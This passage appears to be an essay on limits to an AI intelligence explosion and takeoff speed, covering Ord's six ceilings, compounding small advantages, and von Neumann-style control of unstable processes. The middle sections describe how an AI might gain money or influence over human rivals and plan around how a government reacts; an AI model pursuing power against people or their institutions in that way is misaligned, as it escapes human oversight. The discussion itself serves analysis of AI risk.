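Heylighen's argument gives good reason to think that an isolated AI would stall, but it has less force against the AI systems that companies are building. These systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, which records people's experience of the world, and they run programs and see the results. They could go on learning, though in some fields only as fast as they could get results from outside.

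### Ord's ceilings

Even an AI with plenty of contact with the world would stop improving at some point. Ord lists six possible ceilings, given here roughly from the lowest to the highest:

- **An early stall.** The first self-improving AI may have weaknesses that stop its progress before anything else does.
- **Training data.** Many skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, or that is hard to put into words.
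- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best possible program of some other kind.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy.
- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, and could still lose an unfair game. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen, for example, could lose to a strong human.

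An intelligence explosion could stop far below the last of these, but Ord complains that people often assume it would not, and so imagine an AI that knows everything or reasons perfectly. Two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. Growing size and complexity could also stop an AI long before it got close to perfection.

The limits on algorithms and hardware are probably less final than they look. An AI that had reached the limit of neural networks might invent a better method, as Go programmers did when they adopted tree search, and it would presumably be better at this than people are. But good new methods are hard to find, so it might be stuck for years.

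Reaching more stars would help an AI, but far too slowly to produce an intelligence explosion. An AI that spread through space at a constant speed would reach about eight times as many stars each time its travel time doubled. If it took 1,000 years to reach a certain number of stars, it would need another 1,000 years to reach eight times as many, then 2,000 more for the next eightfold increase.

None of this shows how high the limits are. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns everything it knows from one lifetime of experience, so the limits on hardware, algorithms and data can't all be below the human level. They could be slightly above it or a million times higher.

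### Why being better than everyone else may be enough

Power usually depends on doing better than one's rivals. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the English Channel storms about a day and a half in advance. German forecasters, who had much less data from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to last, and Field Marshal Rommel went home to Germany. The Allied forecast looked ahead far less than the two-week limit, but it gave the Allies an advantage because it was better than the German one.

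Small advantages also compound. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that a chess program with a 94% chance of winning one game against Magnus Carlsen would win 99.8% of five-game matches against him. If gains multiply across the stages of a project, an AI that did each of ten stages 10% better than its rivals could produce a result 2.6 times as good.

An AI can often make plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. A farmer who doesn't know next month's weather can build a reservoir, and an AI that doesn't know how a government will react can similarly look for a plan that works whatever the government does. Such plans take more resources than a plan made with perfect foresight, but the AI's human rivals don't have it either.

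Branwen adds that someone who can't predict an unstable process may still be able to control it, an idea he takes from the mathematician John von Neumann. You can balance a broom on your hand without knowing where it will be in a minute, because you only have to see which way it is tipping and correct it. This works as long as you can observe and act faster than the errors grow.

Controlling the weather would be much harder. The adjustments in Vonich and Hakim's experiment were no larger than typical measurement errors, which suggests that small pushes could have large effects, but the adjustments were made all over the world at once. lazygraduatestudent also objected that some problems, such as solving Go, are hard without being unstable, so there is nothing to control, which is true, but few routes to power require solving Go.

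The reply therefore seems strong, and it works because omnipotence is a demanding standard. An AI isn't omnipotent if even one physically possible goal is beyond it, such as knowing the weather on a date next year or reading a well-protected message. But an AI that wants money or influence has many possible routes and needs only one to work.

Chaos, Go and good codes show that no reasoner can be literally omnipotent, but they have little effect on takeoff speed. People already face the same limits, and an AI doesn't have to forecast next year's weather to design a better AI. Slow experiments, scarce data and an early stall do affect takeoff speed. Their effect differs between fields, because researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients, whereas the wait in most AI research is for computers. An AI could become far better than people at designing AI within a few years and still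 need many more years to test its medicines and build its factories.
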